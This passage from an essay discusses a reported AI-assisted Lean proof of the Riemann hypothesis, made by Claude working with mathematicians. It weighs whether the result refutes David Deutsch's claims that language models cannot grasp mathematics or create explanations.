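The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code proves exactly that statement. Several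 independently written checking programs also accepted the proof. The volunteers look forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary language. It passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, among the first to react, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years, and a writer for *Quanta* predicted that mathematicians would accept the proof before anyone understood it.

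The proof is opaque in a different way from AlphaZero's network. It is an argument made of statements, and a mathematician can pick out any one of them and ask whether it is interesting, whether it holds more generally or whether there is a shorter route to it, which nobody can do with a single weight in the network. The proof easily meets Popper's condition that somebody could in principle decipher it, and the obstacle is mostly its length. One number theorist whom Torres mentions said it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so people will probably recognise a good deal of it.

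Even a short proof can leave its reader without an explanation. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, mentioned Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer search a list in far fewer steps than an ordinary one. The algorithm fits on a page, and he can follow it line by line and prove that it works, but he has no intuition of *why* it works. Checking a proof is therefore not the same as understanding. Deutsch also thinks that mathematics depends on guesswork, even though it has proofs. In a later part of his conversations on nav.al, he says that a mathematical discovery is a conjecture about necessary truth, so mathematics differs from other fields in its subject matter but not in how people find things out.

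### What Deutsch said would prove him wrong

In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch compared language models to pupils who do so many practice papers that they get a feel for what maths tests are like without learning any maths. He then said, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He expected that they wouldn't prove it or anything like it, though they might do amazing things while trying.

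The last part came true almost literally in August. Whether what happened in November met his condition depends on who "they" are. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres cites *Quanta*'s description of months of repeated work under expert guidance. Deutsch could fairly say that a mathematician and a program proved the hypothesis together.

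That settles how to share the credit, but Deutsch had set the condition to test whether language models have any grasp of mathematics beyond a feel for what it looks like. A pupil who had only learned to pass tests would not come up with the crucial suggestion, or break a record in number theory with no expert help beyond what was already in print. He seems to have been wrong on this point.

In 2022 Deutsch made a broader claim, telling TNO that thinking is a matter of speculation and criticism, as Popper taught, and that no computer program could do it. This is still true of AlphaZero, which never states anything that could be criticised. But the claim is very hard to maintain for all programs after August 2026, because Claude made guesses, stated them, had them criticised, gave up the ones that failed and used one of the failures to make a better guess.

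Deutsch might reply that Claude only recombined other people's discoveries, and Anthropic does describe the result as a combination of several earlier lines of work. But mathematicians often build on one another's results, and the experts who wrote those earlier papers had not drawn this conclusion from them. Deutsch might also credit Claude's programmers, as he did with the walking robot, but they would have had to supply a proof that nobody knew.

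His comment after the exchange with Altman supports a stronger reply. If thinking is mainly about choosing what to think about, other people did the main part, because Claude didn't choose the problem. Sumner set it in August, and Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since his student days.

But a doctoral student can understand a proof they find even if their supervisor chose the problem. So the fact that Claude didn't choose its problem may be a reason to deny that it is a person, but it isn't much of a reason to deny that it created an explanation of why so many zeros must lie on the line. Deutsch believes that anything able to create explanatory knowledge is a person, so he would have to accept that Claude is one, deny that its argument explains anything, or allow that a program can create some explanations without being able to create them all.

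Claude did make smaller choices. After a day of failures, Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed seven and pursued four. One of those four led to a question about positive directions that nobody had asked, and that question led to the record-breaking argument.
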